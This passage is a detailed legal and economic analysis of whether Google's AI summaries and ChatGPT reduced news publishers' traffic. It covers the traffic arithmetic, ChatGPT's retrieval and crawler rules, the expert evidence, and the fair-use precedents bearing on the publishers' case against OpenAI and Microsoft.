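The publisher loses 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.50, or 6 per cent, of its visits. If the summaries eliminated every visit from those searches, it would lose only 12 per cent. The next table repeats the calculation with rates from the studies. The shares of visits from search are assumptions in every row.

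| Case | Visits from search | Searches with a summary | Fall in clicks | Fall in total visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented publisher | 40% | 30% | 50% | 6% |
| Every such click disappears | 40% | 30% | 100% | 12% |
| Pew's rates, March 2025 | 40% | 18% | 47% | 3.4% |
| Agarwal and Sen's rates, early 2026 | 40% | 41% | 40% | 6.6% |
| The same rates at a site more reliant on search | 60% | 41% | 40% | 9.8% |

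A publisher that gets 40 per cent of its visits from search would have to lose 62.5 per cent of those visits for its total visits to fall by a quarter. Summaries that cut clicks by 40 per cent would reduce its total visits by only 16 per cent, even if they appeared on every search.

The same arithmetic can reconcile DMG Media's 89 per cent with the small effect on total traffic that the Daily Mail's director of search described, because she said most of its search visitors look for the Mail by name. Suppose search brings 40 per cent of visits, a quarter of those come from searches that don't name the Mail, and summaries appear for 30 per cent of that quarter. Even if every summary cut clicks by 89 per cent, the Mail would lose less than 3 per cent of its visits.

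The formula leaves out possible losses from searches that people moved to AI Mode, and from readers who would have found a site through Google and later returned directly. No published experiment has lasted long enough to measure the loss of those return visits.

It also counts visits, whereas DCN counted unique visitors, which fall faster when a site loses occasional readers. If 70 per cent of a publisher's unique visitors came only once a month, from search, the invented publisher's rates would reduce its unique visitors by 10.5 per cent, compared with a 6 per cent fall in visits. AI Overviews could therefore account for a substantial part of a 25 per cent fall in unique visitors at such a publisher. At Pew's rates for March 2025, the same publisher would lose about 6 per cent of its unique visitors.

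## ChatGPT retrieval and the visits it replaces or sends

Researchers can measure the effect of Google's AI summaries by hiding them and counting the extra clicks on the results underneath. The same test doesn't work for ChatGPT, which has no ordinary results page under its answers. Without ChatGPT, a user might have searched Google, gone straight to a news site, or never looked for an answer. The best-known numbers in the court filings do not distinguish between these possibilities. The most direct evidence on lost visits comes from an economist OpenAI hired, who found no effect.

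### How ChatGPT finds and uses a page

The account of Browse in OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), its summary judgment motion, and the company's launch post, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024), together give the following steps:

1. **Question.** A user types something like "when does MoMA open today".
2. **Decision to search.** ChatGPT chooses whether to consult the web, or the user clicks a search icon. If it does not search, the model answers from what it learned in training.
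3. **Query.** ChatGPT rewrites the question and adds context, as in "MoMA NYC opening hours July 23, 2026".
4. **Index.** A search provider receives the query and returns links with short snippets of text. Browse used Bing, whose own crawler had already collected the pages. ChatGPT search uses outside search providers too, as well as material that partner publishers supply directly.
5. **Live fetch.** ChatGPT picks the results that look relevant and may request those pages from the publishers' servers.
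6. **Passages.** Browse selects a limited excerpt from each page and gives it to the model along with the question. The user doesn't see these excerpts.
7. **Answer.** The model combines facts from several pages in its own words, with a limit on how many words it may take from any one source. The answer includes links, and a button opens a list of sources.

OpenAI says that more than 96 per cent of the copies the publishers attribute to Browse stopped at the fourth step, when ChatGPT had received a snippet from Bing but had not contacted the publisher's site. An answer written from such a snippet leaves no record on the publisher's servers.

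The 96 per cent is a share of alleged copies, not of answers. If every search returned snippets from 25 of the publishers' articles and ChatGPT opened one of them, 96 per cent of the copies would be snippets only, even though every answer drew on a full article.

OpenAI's motion reproduces an exchange from 26 September 2024 in which a user asked when Hurricane Helene would make landfall. Without ChatGPT, that person could have found the answer from a weather service, a television station or any of hundreds of newspapers. So even when ChatGPT replaces a website visit, the lost visit may not have been to the site of a plaintiff or a DCN member.

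### OpenAI's crawlers and robots.txt

A crawler is a program that requests web pages automatically and identifies itself by name. Site owners use a file called robots.txt to list the crawlers they want to keep out. An entry can be as short as two lines, with `User-agent: GPTBot` to name the crawler and `Disallow: /` to ask it to stay away from the whole site.

OpenAI uses different names for different purposes, so a publisher can refuse training but still appear in ChatGPT's search results.

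| Name | Purpose | Effect of an exclusion in robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | Collects pages that OpenAI may use for training | Signals that OpenAI should not train on the site's content |
| OAI-SearchBot | Finds pages for ChatGPT's search answers | Keeps the site out of those answers, although a plain link to it may still appear |
| ChatGPT-User | Opens a page in response to a user's request | Possibly none, because OpenAI says the rules "may not apply" to requests that users start |

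If a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may crawl a page once and use the copy for both training and search. A publisher's server logs therefore don't always show why OpenAI collected a page.

OpenAI's policy on ChatGPT-User has changed. In *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), which announced browsing in March 2023, OpenAI promised that ChatGPT-User would honour robots.txt. But when OpenAI relaunched the feature that September, it listed following robots.txt as one of the updates since the first launch, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Relaunches Browse With Bing Respecting Robots.txt Protocols* (2023). The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the discrepancy bears on OpenAI's argument that publishers who did not exclude the crawler had given it an implied licence. On 9 December 2025, three weeks before the end of the longest period DCN could have measured, OpenAI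 removed the wording that applied robots.txt to ChatGPT-User, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*.

Crawlers can ignore the file, so some publishers also configure their servers to refuse OpenAI's crawlers. According to PPC Land, The Intercept blocked OpenAI's crawler in January 2024 and the Times added a server-level block on ChatGPT-User that April. OpenAI's motion cites a Reuters Institute finding that 48 per cent of the most widely used news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023.

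ChatGPT can replace visits to a publisher's site even when the publisher blocks OpenAI's crawlers. It can still get a snippet of a blocked article from Bing, unless the publisher also blocks Microsoft's crawler and so gives up its place in Bing's results. It can also find the same facts in another outlet's report. A reader who learns of a Times investigation this way may not need to visit the Times, even though OpenAI never opened the newspaper's page.

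### When browsing and search arrived

ChatGPT could not look anything up when it launched in November 2022, and its early web access was limited.

| Date | Feature | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March 2023 | Browsing plugin | A small group from a waiting list, beginning with paying subscribers |
| Late September 2023 | Relaunched as Browse with Bing | Paying individuals and businesses |
| 31 October 2024 | ChatGPT search | Paying individuals and teams, and people on a waiting list |
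| 16 December 2024 | ChatGPT search | Everyone with an account, where ChatGPT was available |
| 5 February 2025 | ChatGPT search | Anyone, without an account |

Lazzaro (2023) reports in *ChatGPT plugs into the internet's real-time data firehose—again* that, before the September relaunch, OpenAI had released browsing in June and quickly withdrawn it because it was bypassing paywalls and privacy settings. OpenAI itself dates the original launch to May.

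Given these dates, ChatGPT could have caused part of a fall between 2023 and 2025. If DCN compared whole years, it compared a year when at most paying customers had browsing with one when every account holder had ChatGPT search throughout. But ChatGPT search did not reach all account holders until nearly two-thirds of the way through the three years, so it cannot have caused losses in 2023 or most of 2024, such as the collapse in Facebook referrals.

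For current news, these dates matter more than the launch of ChatGPT. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI argues in its reply to the motion that ChatGPT can discuss the news because it can browse the web, and that the publishers confuse browsing with training.

ChatGPT could answer many questions about recipes, health and how mortgages work using its training alone, so it may have begun replacing visits to advice sites before 2023. DCN's comparison would miss any loss from before its starting date.

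### The 1,500 crawls per referral

The publishers' motion cites figures from the chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web pages for site owners. He said that in 2015 Google crawled two pages for every visitor it sent to a site, and that by June 2025 the ratio was 18 to 1 for Google and 1,500 to 1 for OpenAI.

The calculation is:

**crawl-to-referral ratio = pages crawled ÷ visits sent**

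Cloudflare sees requests only to sites that use its network, so its sample is limited to its customers. It also has a commercial interest, since it launched a service in July 2025 that lets publishers charge AI companies for crawling. Cloudflare's breakdown by company put OpenAI at 1,091 crawls per referral in mid-2025, about a quarter below the figure in the motion. A dashboard it opened in July 2026 showed ratios from 118 to nearly 50,000.

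The ratio is good evidence that OpenAI crawls many more pages than it sends visitors. It is much weaker evidence of how many readers publishers have lost, because crawling and reading can change independently. If OpenAI crawled twice as many pages to train its next model, the ratio would double even if readers' habits stayed the same. One crawled page might contribute to many answers or to none, and an answer written from a Bing snippet adds nothing to OpenAI's crawl count.

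Nor does a lower ratio mean a smaller loss. Google's ratio is about one-eightieth of OpenAI's, but Google had far more visitors to withdraw.

### The 24 verbatim matches in 20 million chats

OpenAI's most prominent number comes from a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations that the publishers requested. In November 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who supervises the exchange of evidence, ordered OpenAI to hand over that many consumer chats with identifying details removed, according to a letter from the News Plaintiffs (2025).

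OpenAI objected that the order would expose its users' private information. In a letter of 14 November, OpenAI (2025) preferred its own proposal to select potentially relevant chats, partly by searching for word sequences matching the publishers' articles. That search alone would have missed answers that paraphrased an article. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026) reports that Stein rejected OpenAI's objections in January 2026, while the publishers were also pressing for millions of deleted chats.

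OpenAI's expert searched the 20 million chats for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction, or about one in 830,000 chats. OpenAI says the publishers' own experts found rates between one in 900,000 and one in 50 million, depending on the plaintiff. The longest passages OpenAI cites were 29 and 43 words.

The publishers' experts also tried to extract articles from OpenAI's models with more than 250 million prompts, partly using models and settings unavailable in the ordinary chatbot. OpenAI says they recovered text from fewer than 2.6 per cent of the articles, and on average less than 4.4 per cent of each of those. The results are some evidence of what the models retain, but ordinary readers do not use ChatGPT this way.

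The 24 matches are fairly strong evidence that people rarely get a publisher's exact sentences from ChatGPT, but they are almost no evidence about visits. If someone doesn't open a news site because ChatGPT told her an election result in its own words, the publisher loses a visit but no match is counted.

The 20 million chats also cover much more than news, including requests to write computer code, plan holidays and draft letters. If 1 per cent of them concerned the news, the sample would contain 200,000 chats that could have replaced a visit to a publisher's site. A more relevant measure would be how often users clicked through from chats in which ChatGPT cited or drew on a publisher's article.

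### Expert evidence on lost visits

Avi Goldfarb, the economist OpenAI hired, examined data on individual users to see how adopting ChatGPT affected their visits to the plaintiffs' websites. He found no effect. The data were too sparse for The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting, so he analysed those sites' overall traffic instead and again found no effect. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticise his work but offer no statistical analysis of their own to show that ChatGPT reduced traffic.

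User-level data are much better suited to the question than an industry total because they can show whether the people who started using ChatGPT are the ones who stopped visiting news sites. But people choose when to adopt ChatGPT, and those who do may have been reading more online anyway. For example, someone who becomes more interested in a subject could both ask ChatGPT about it and visit more news sites, which would hide any substitution.

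The timing of adoption is another difficulty. Someone who started using ChatGPT in early 2023 did so well over a year before ChatGPT search arrived. If Goldfarb compared that person's visits before and after adoption, the result could largely reflect the use of a chatbot that had no information about that day's news.

A finding of "no effect" can also come from an imprecise estimate. If the study estimated that ChatGPT reduced visits by 3 per cent, with a margin of error of five percentage points either way, the result would not differ significantly from zero. OpenAI's public motion gives neither the estimate nor the margin. Stein can see the full report, along with a passage in which the publishers' expert describes traffic at the Times, the Alden newspapers and Ziff Davis since ChatGPT's release. The public version of that passage omits the words describing each change.

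Goldfarb's result is therefore the best published evidence on the plaintiffs' sites, but it only weakly supports the claim that no site lost traffic. DCN's members include entertainment publishers, whose readers may behave differently from Times readers.

The publishers' most relevant evidence concerns Microsoft. Their motion cites internal Microsoft records of lower click-through rates from Copilot than from ordinary Bing search to websites belonging to the Times, the Alden newspapers and Ziff Davis, but the size of the drop is redacted. MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026) reports that the publishers also quote Microsoft's lead counsel on the advantage of chatbots, which "are actually designed to answer your question" rather than supply a list of links.

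Comparing the Copilot and Bing rates comes closer to measuring substitution than any crawl count does, because both rates come from one company and concern the same publishers. But the comparison is not an experiment, and people may ask Copilot different questions than they ask Bing. Someone who asks Copilot for help with an email, for example, would not have clicked on a news article anyway.

### How many visits chatbots send

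Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Top US news sites lost 32% of traffic since 2024* that generative AI services supplied an average of 0.4 per cent of visits to the 50 largest US news sites, based on Press Gazette's analysis of Similarweb data. Search supplied an average of 30 per cent. Generative AI's share was 0.2 per cent at the New York Times, 1.1 per cent at The Hill and 1.7 per cent at Reuters. These figures cover all chatbots, so ChatGPT's share is smaller.

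Chatbots sent the Times about 800,000 visits in July, or 0.2 per cent of its 406.3 million. Applying the average share to all 50 sites gives roughly 12 million chatbot visits out of 3.1 billion. The same sites had nearly 0.7 billion fewer visits from search than two years earlier, so chatbots replaced less than 2 per cent of that loss. Fischer (2026) also reports in *Media Trends* that AI referrals are growing but remain far too small to offset the decline in search and social media traffic.

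Publishers' decisions affect these shares. The Times blocks several of OpenAI's crawlers, which may reduce the number of links to its articles in ChatGPT's answers. Reuters also blocks some, but OpenAI names Reuters as a partner it consulted on ChatGPT search. The gap between the two publishers is therefore little evidence of how willing ChatGPT's users are to click.

Similarweb probably misses some chatbot referrals, because visits from a chatbot's app can arrive with no recorded source ("dark social"). In Chartbeat's separate network, dark social's share of traffic rose three percentage points between 2024 and January 2026. If chatbots accounted for a tenth of that rise, they would add 0.3 points, almost as much as their entire recorded share.

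### Why these counts cannot show lost visits

A lost visit is one that would have happened without ChatGPT. Neither the crawl ratio nor the referral share includes that number, as a simple formula shows:

**net visits lost = answers × (share of users who would have visited − share who click through)**

A hypothetical publisher gets one million visits a month, including 4,000 from ChatGPT, a referral share of 0.4 per cent. OpenAI's bots request six million of its pages, or 1,500 for every visit ChatGPT sends. ChatGPT gives 400,000 answers on subjects the publisher covers, and 1 per cent of users click through to its site. The next table varies only the share of users who would have visited the site if ChatGPT did not exist.

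| Would have visited without ChatGPT | Visits replaced | Net effect on visits | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2,000 | +2,000 | +0.2% |
| 1% | 4,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 10% | 40,000 | −36,000 | −3.5% |
| 50% | 200,000 | −196,000 | −16.4% |

The publisher's visits could have risen slightly or fallen by a sixth with the same referral share and crawl ratio. A small referral share is a concern only if ChatGPT's users used to be the publisher's readers.

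Many of those users would otherwise have searched Google, where an AI summary might now keep them from clicking anyway. At the rate Agarwal and Sen found for searches with a visible summary, websites lose only about 0.37 clicks for each such search that moves to ChatGPT.

An experiment could estimate the missing share by withholding ChatGPT search from randomly chosen users and recording how many more news sites they visited than users who kept it. OpenAI is well placed to run one because it controls who gets the feature, but it would need participants to share their browsing outside ChatGPT.

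### How much of DCN's fall could be due to OpenAI

The referral share allows a rough test of the scale of the traffic loss. If chatbots send 0.4 per cent of a publisher's visits, the total loss depends on the net number of visits the publisher loses for each one they send.

| Net visits lost per visit sent | Fall in total visits |
|---|---|
| 8 | 3% |
| 20 | 7% |
| 40 | 14% |
| 83 | 25% |

The first row uses the ratio from Agarwal and Sen's experiment, in which websites lost roughly eight clicks to Google's summaries for each click they gained from the summaries' links. At the same ratio, chatbots would account for a loss of about 3 per cent of visits. The ratio would have to be ten times as high to account for a loss of a quarter.

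ChatGPT could well be worse for publishers than this analogy implies, because its users have no list of ordinary results below the answer. Some referrals also go unrecorded, and if the true referral share were 0.8 per cent, the loss in the first row would be about 6 per cent. But many people ask ChatGPT questions they would never have taken to a publisher. The 0.4 per cent figure also dates from July 2026, after DCN's period, and referrals had been growing, so the share was probably lower during that period.

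OpenAI is responsible for only part of any chatbot loss. According to Comscore figures reported by Guaglione, ChatGPT's share of chatbot prompts fell from 70 per cent in January 2026 to 50 per cent in June, while Google's Gemini rose to 30 per cent and Anthropic's Claude to 11 per cent. If ChatGPT sent half of the recorded referrals in July, it would account for about 1.6 percentage points of the 3 per cent loss. Its share was probably larger in 2025, when it had fewer strong competitors, but fewer people were using chatbots then. All other assistants together received only about 9 per cent of prompts in June, so Copilot's effect on the industry's total is likely to be small even if its click-through rates are very low.

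Google's summaries were already common by then, appearing on 25.8 per cent of desktop Google searches in July 2025, according to Comscore. If a publisher gets 40 per cent of its visits from search, and clicks fall by 40 per cent on searches that show a summary, it would lose about 4 per cent of its visits. Adding 3 per cent for chatbots still leaves most of a 25 per cent fall unexplained, although unique visitors could fall further than visits.

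This calculation may overstate Google's responsibility for the decline in its referrals, which depend on how many searches people make as well as how often they click. When someone asks ChatGPT instead of searching Google, the publisher sees only that Google sent one fewer visitor. The experiments on AI Overviews do not measure these losses because they compare what happens after people have decided to use Google.

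Even the steep loss of search visits to guides and explainers could be due to ChatGPT, Google's summaries or both, since each can answer the questions those pages cover. In *Axios says AI is breaking the link economy*, Abu-Fadel notes that the traffic data do not show where the missing users went.

On the published evidence, OpenAI probably caused a few percentage points of the fall at most, and its effect on some publishers may plausibly be close to zero. A much larger effect is possible only if ChatGPT replaces dozens of visits to publishers for each one it sends, and neither side has published data that show this. The evidence on clicks fits better in Penske Media's separate antitrust case against Google over AI search, because the Pew study examined Google users and Google is the defendant. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that the study is part of the argument in that case.

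## Whether lost traffic counts in the fair-use decision

Lost visitors help the publishers under the fourth factor only if the defendants' copying caused the loss and copyright law treats that kind of loss as harm. DCN's figures are weak evidence on both points. They reached Judge Stein in a brief rather than in testimony. He is also bound by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, which has held that copyright generally does not protect an author against losing a reader who only needed a fact. Lost traffic is more relevant to retrieval than to training, and it would matter most if ChatGPT or Copilot reproduced the wording or structure of the articles they replaced.

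### Facts in an amicus brief

Under Rule 56 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs summary judgment, a party asserting that a fact is settled or disputed must cite material such as documents, sworn testimony or an expert's report. The other side can object if that material could not be presented to a jury in an admissible form. A brief is argument, not evidence, so DCN's claim that unique visitors fell by a quarter cannot by itself settle a factual dispute or create one. DCN also had little room to explain its figures because, according to Rijo, Stein limited amicus briefs to 6,000 words.

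A party that wanted to prove the fall in traffic would normally have used an expert, who would have had to disclose the data and the method. OpenAI's lawyers could then have questioned the expert under oath. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party would also have had to show that the testimony was probably based on sufficient data and reliable methods. These steps would have revealed the details missing from published reporting on DCN's figure.

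OpenAI has sought this kind of detail before. In September 2025, it asked the court to make the book authors hand over documents behind their claim that ChatGPT had changed financial trends in publishing, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Authors Must Show Industry Harm Evidence in AI Suit* (2025). The Authors Guild says both sides finished gathering facts and questioning experts in the summer of 2026, before DCN filed its brief. Stein could reopen that stage, but that would delay his ruling.

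A judge can accept some facts without evidence by taking judicial notice of them. Rule 201 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows this when nobody could reasonably dispute the fact, because it is common knowledge locally or can be confirmed from an unquestionably accurate source. The date OpenAI launched ChatGPT probably qualifies, but an estimate of how many people visited a chosen group of publishers almost certainly does not.

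Rule 201 covers only adjudicative facts, which are facts about the parties and events in the case. Judges have more freedom with legislative facts, which are general facts that help them decide what a legal rule should be. The number of readers Ziff Davis lost to ChatGPT is an adjudicative fact. Stein could rely on a brief, a newspaper or an academic paper to learn whether AI answers tend to reduce the money available for journalism, because that is a legislative fact. He could therefore cite DCN's figures to describe the state of the industry, but not to find that any plaintiff lost a quarter of its visitors.

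He has evidence from the parties on that narrower question, including the study of individual users by OpenAI's economist, Avi Goldfarb, and Microsoft's records of clicks from Copilot. OpenAI also points out that Ziff Davis did not list generative AI as a material risk in its annual report for 2025. Companies have reasons to word such reports carefully, but this one does concern a plaintiff.

The publishers may not need an industry-wide figure, because OpenAI and Microsoft have to prove fair use. Stein must also read disputed evidence in the publishers' favour when he considers the defendants' motions. If the publishers' experts have raised a serious doubt about Goldfarb's method, a jury may have to resolve it, even though those experts offer no estimate of their own. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court said that a jury can decide factual questions, such as how much harm a market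 suffered, while a judge decides whether the use was fair.

### The struck study of AI-written books

In October, Stein struck "Generative AI Floods and Dilutes the Market for Books", a study by Tuhin Chakrabarty, one of the book authors' experts. OpenAI and Microsoft contended that the book authors' lawyers had funded the work, which the plaintiffs and the paper's authors denied in sworn declarations. On 2 October 2026 the plaintiffs said they would no longer rely on the paper, and four days later Stein granted the motion to strike it in a single paragraph. PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026) reports that he also struck a supplemental report by Michael Lasinski, another of the plaintiffs' experts.

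The order applies only to the class actions by book authors. In it, Stein did not decide who paid for the paper, rule on any other evidence of market harm, or find that AI-written books leave human authors' sales intact. The news publishers can therefore still use their own traffic evidence.

By contrast, no party offered DCN's figures as evidence, so the defendants had nothing to strike and the figures remain in the court file. An outside group could cite Chakrabarty's paper in the same way, because the order binds only the book authors, but Stein would have no more reason to rely on it than on DCN's figures.

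### From copying to a loss that counts

A fall in traffic supports the publishers' case on the fourth factor only if five things are true.

1. OpenAI or Microsoft copied protected expression from a plaintiff's article. A visitor count has no bearing on this.
2. The copy contributed to an answer. DCN's total covers many publishers, so it cannot separate those whose articles ChatGPT uses every day from those it never retrieves.
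3. The answer replaced a visit that the reader would otherwise have made. DCN's total also includes people who left because of Google, Facebook or a loss of interest in the news.
4. The lost visit reduced the market for the article, or its value. DCN says that revenue had started to decline, but gives no amount, and the statute refers to "the copyrighted work" rather than to a company's income.
5. The reader would have come for the way the article was written, and not just for a fact in it. A visitor count does not record what people came for.

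Each requirement reduces how many lost visitors can count. Suppose a site had 100 visitors in 2023 and 75 in 2025, and ChatGPT caused three of the 25 losses. If two of those three visitors only wanted to check a date or a score, the loss that counts is one visitor in 100.

OpenAI also says that two-thirds of the Times articles in the case date from before 1981. It argues that even if people did learn the contents of those articles from ChatGPT, demand for today's news would be unaffected. This argument is strong for training but weaker for retrieval, because ChatGPT browses mainly to find recent information.

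The publishers have a good answer to the objection that OpenAI caused only a small part of the decline, based on *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a case about a rap parody of a pop song. The Supreme Court told judges to consider the effect if conduct like the defendant's became "unrestricted and widespread". The publishers can therefore argue that visits lost to Google's AI Overviews show what would happen if every company did what OpenAI does.

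This is probably the best legal use for industry-wide traffic evidence. The two randomized experiments on Google's summaries would be much better evidence for it than DCN's total, because they isolate the effect of the summaries. OpenAI replies that repeating facts causes no harm that copyright recognises, however many companies do it.

### Readers who only want a fact

That reply relies on *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), usually called *Google Books*. Google had scanned millions of books without permission so that people could search their text. For each search it showed up to three snippets from a book, each usually about an eighth of a page. The Second Circuit held that this was fair use.

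The court accepted that snippets would cause authors to lose some sales. It gave the example of a student who needs to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio and finds the year, 1921, in a snippet from a biography. The student may then have no reason to buy or borrow the book. But the author does not own the date, and Google could have told the student the answer without infringing copyright. The court concluded that lost sales of this kind generally involve interests that copyright does not protect. It also required a "meaningful or significant effect" on the market, so a few lost sales are not enough.

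OpenAI argues that this reasoning defeats the publishers' theory. The publishers' experts say that ChatGPT replaces news content because it satisfies people's demand for information, but a publisher cannot own information. OpenAI also cites *NXIVM v. Ross Institute* (2004), in which the Second Circuit said that the relevant market is the one for the plaintiff's expression.

The argument particularly weakens a figure based on unique visitors, because that measure is especially sensitive to the loss of occasional readers from search, and these readers are the most likely to want only a fact.

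However, the Second Circuit also relied on the limits Google built into its service. Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one page in every ten. It showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks and books of short poems, because a single snippet might give readers everything they wanted. ChatGPT has no equivalent limits. It is designed to answer the question completely, and it can draw on several articles to do so.

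The publishers can therefore argue that the court approved a tool for finding books, not a replacement for reading them. OpenAI can argue that its case is stronger than Google's because it shows readers far less of the original wording. The court's discussion of Roosevelt's illness favours OpenAI, because an author has no more right to a fact in a complete answer than in a fragment.

### Summaries that copy expression

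Copyright protects a reporter's wording and can protect how the reporter selects and arranges facts. An answer that follows an article too closely can infringe even if it changes most of the words.

The Second Circuit applied this rule to news in *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999). Comline sold English abstracts of Japanese business articles. The court agreed that anyone may report the facts in an article, and OpenAI cites the case for that principle. But the court rejected Comline's fair-use defence and found that most of the abstracts infringed because they closely followed the structure and wording of the originals.

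Stein has already ruled on AI summaries twice, both times at an early stage when he had to assume the plaintiffs' factual claims were true. In April 2025 he rejected the Center for Investigative Reporting's claim that ChatGPT's summaries of its articles infringed, because works that share only facts and ideas are not substantially similar. In October 2025 he let the book authors' claims over ChatGPT's outputs continue. He relied on two outputs about George R.R. Martin's novels, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025). Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) explains that he thought a reasonable jury could find such outputs substantially similar to the books.

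The two rulings are compatible. A detailed summary of a novel can reproduce protected expression because the novelist invented the plot and characters, whereas a summary of a news story may reproduce none because the reporter did not invent the events.

Another Manhattan judge, Colleen McMahon, took a more favourable view of publishers' claims in November 2025. She refused to dismiss a group of publishers' claim against Cohere, a Canadian AI company, over its chatbot's summaries of their articles. Some of the summaries went well beyond reciting facts and resembled the originals in style and organisation. She did not decide whether the summaries infringed or whether fair use would excuse them. Her ruling does not bind Stein, but it shows that the result depends on the chatbot's particular answer.

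The available traffic figures do not show whether the answers that replaced visits were close paraphrases or bare facts. To find out, a researcher would have to judge how closely each answer followed its source, then compare how often people clicked through from each kind.

### How earlier rulings treated market harm

The table lists the Second Circuit rulings most relevant to the fourth factor, followed by two 2025 rulings from federal trial judges in California.

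| Case | What the defendant did | Fair use? | Main reasoning on market harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Texaco* (1994) | Photocopied journal articles for its scientists | No | Publishers lost fees that a working licensing system could collect |
| *Google Books* (2015) | Scanned books for search and showed snippets | Yes | Snippets were too limited to replace a book |
| *TVEyes* (2018) | Recorded television and let clients watch clips | No | The service took revenue from a market that belonged to Fox News |
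| *Internet Archive* (2024) | Scanned whole books and lent them free online | No | The free copies competed directly with licensed e-books |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) | Trained a language model on books | Yes, for training | Competition from new, non-infringing works does not count |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) | Trained a language model on books | Yes | Dilution could count, but the authors had not proved it |

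TVEyes charged businesses about $500 a month to search recordings of television and radio and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The Second Circuit considered the clips separately from the search function, which Fox News did not challenge on appeal. The court inferred a loss to Fox from clients' willingness to pay TVEyes, and did not rely on proof that fewer people watched Fox News. It also rejected the idea that anyone may copy news reports freely because they are factual. The ruling helps publishers more when ChatGPT reproduces their articles at length than when it writes two sentences in its own words, because TVEyes showed its clients the broadcasts themselves.

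In the *Internet Archive* case, the archive's experts found no measurable harm to the publishers' sales or library lending. The Second Circuit was not persuaded and accepted that free, complete copies would harm the market for e-books, even though the publishers had no statistical study of their own. The news publishers can cite this ruling when OpenAI complains that they have no analysis to counter Goldfarb's.

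The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lost partly because they had so little evidence of harm. The Internet Archive case was different because the Archive lent out whole books, while Meta's model produced new text. A court can easily infer harm when a defendant gives away the plaintiff's work, but has more reason to ask for data when an output merely competes with it. ChatGPT's short paraphrases are much closer to the facts of *Kadrey*, so the law is least favourable to the publishers on those outputs, and they most need good traffic evidence there.

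A trial judge in Stein's court has used readers' behaviour as evidence before. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), a monitoring service sent its clients excerpts from news stories with links to the originals. Fewer than one excerpt in 1,000 led to a click. The judge treated the low rate as evidence that clients used the excerpts instead of the stories, and she found no fair use. The Microsoft records comparing clicks from Copilot with clicks from Bing are the same type of evidence. DCN's figures are a different type because they reflect every reason a person might visit a site or stay away.

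### Lost licensing fees

A publisher can also argue that it lost the fee the defendant should have paid. The main precedent is *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, in which Texaco scientists photocopied journal articles for their own files. Publishers had already set up the Copyright Clearance Center to sell permission for such copies, and the Second Circuit counted the unpaid fees as harm.

The court recognised that counting lost licensing fees as harm can become circular. Anyone who relies on fair use avoids paying a fee, so if every possible fee counted, every use would cause harm. The court therefore counted lost fees only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". The present dispute is largely about whether licensing for AI meets that test.

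The Copyright Alliance (2026) argues in its brief that robust markets for training licences already exist. Albanese quotes a joint filing in which publishers' groups call licensing practical and commercially reasonable. The licences that several news companies have signed with OpenAI and Microsoft support this view.

In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) gives three reasons not to count lost licensing fees for training in the fair-use decision: copyright owners cannot control markets for transformative uses, a company may sign a deal to get access to material or avoid a lawsuit without conceding that it needs permission to copy, and licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. The judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* also refused to count these fees.

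The argument from *Texaco* is stronger for retrieval than for training, because publishers already sell AI companies access to current articles, and a company can answer a question about today's news without licensing the whole internet. Even the US government accepts that publishers could keep selling access to live or paywalled material if training were fair use.

Visitor counts have almost nothing to do with the harm from lost licensing fees, because a publisher's readership could hold steady or fall sharply whether or not it collects a fee.

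### Market dilution

Market dilution is the theory that AI output harms a work's market by flooding it with competing material, even if the output copies nothing from that work. Judge Vince Chhabria set out the theory in *Kadrey*, reasoning that a language model can produce huge numbers of competing books, which could weaken the incentive to write that copyright exists to protect. Earlier technologies did not let one act of copying create competition on that scale. He suggested that AI companies would often have to pay for training material, but he ruled for Meta because the authors had barely raised the issue.

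Sag explains in *Copyright and AI Training* that Chhabria took the phrase "indirect substitution" from one of Sag's articles but disagreed with its conclusion. The US Copyright Office endorsed a similar theory in a May 2025 report.

*The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) cites a count in which at least 44 of the 56 amicus briefs discussed the theory. The Association of American Publishers warned that publishers could lose revenue and visibility to a flood of AI-generated text. Unions in the creative industries quoted an early OpenAI employee who predicted that better models would worry genre-fiction authors. The Authors Guild (2026) and its fellow plaintiffs also make the more conventional claim that downloading pirated copies harmed the market for their books.

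Opponents say that dilution is just competition. Authors Alliance, a group that supports wide access to authors' work, argues that the fourth factor covers uses that replace protected expression, not new works that attract the same readers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says that *Bridgerton*'s author has no right to keep AI-assisted romances off the market, even if readers buy them instead of her books. In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup compared the complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well.

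The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) objects that Chhabria treated training and output as one use, although the Supreme Court requires judges to examine each use separately. In the department's view, training cannot replace a book because it shows nothing to the public. An output can replace a book, but it causes relevant harm only if it is substantially similar to that book. The department adds that Joan Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked, and that if dilution counted, she would have owed him something whenever she published.

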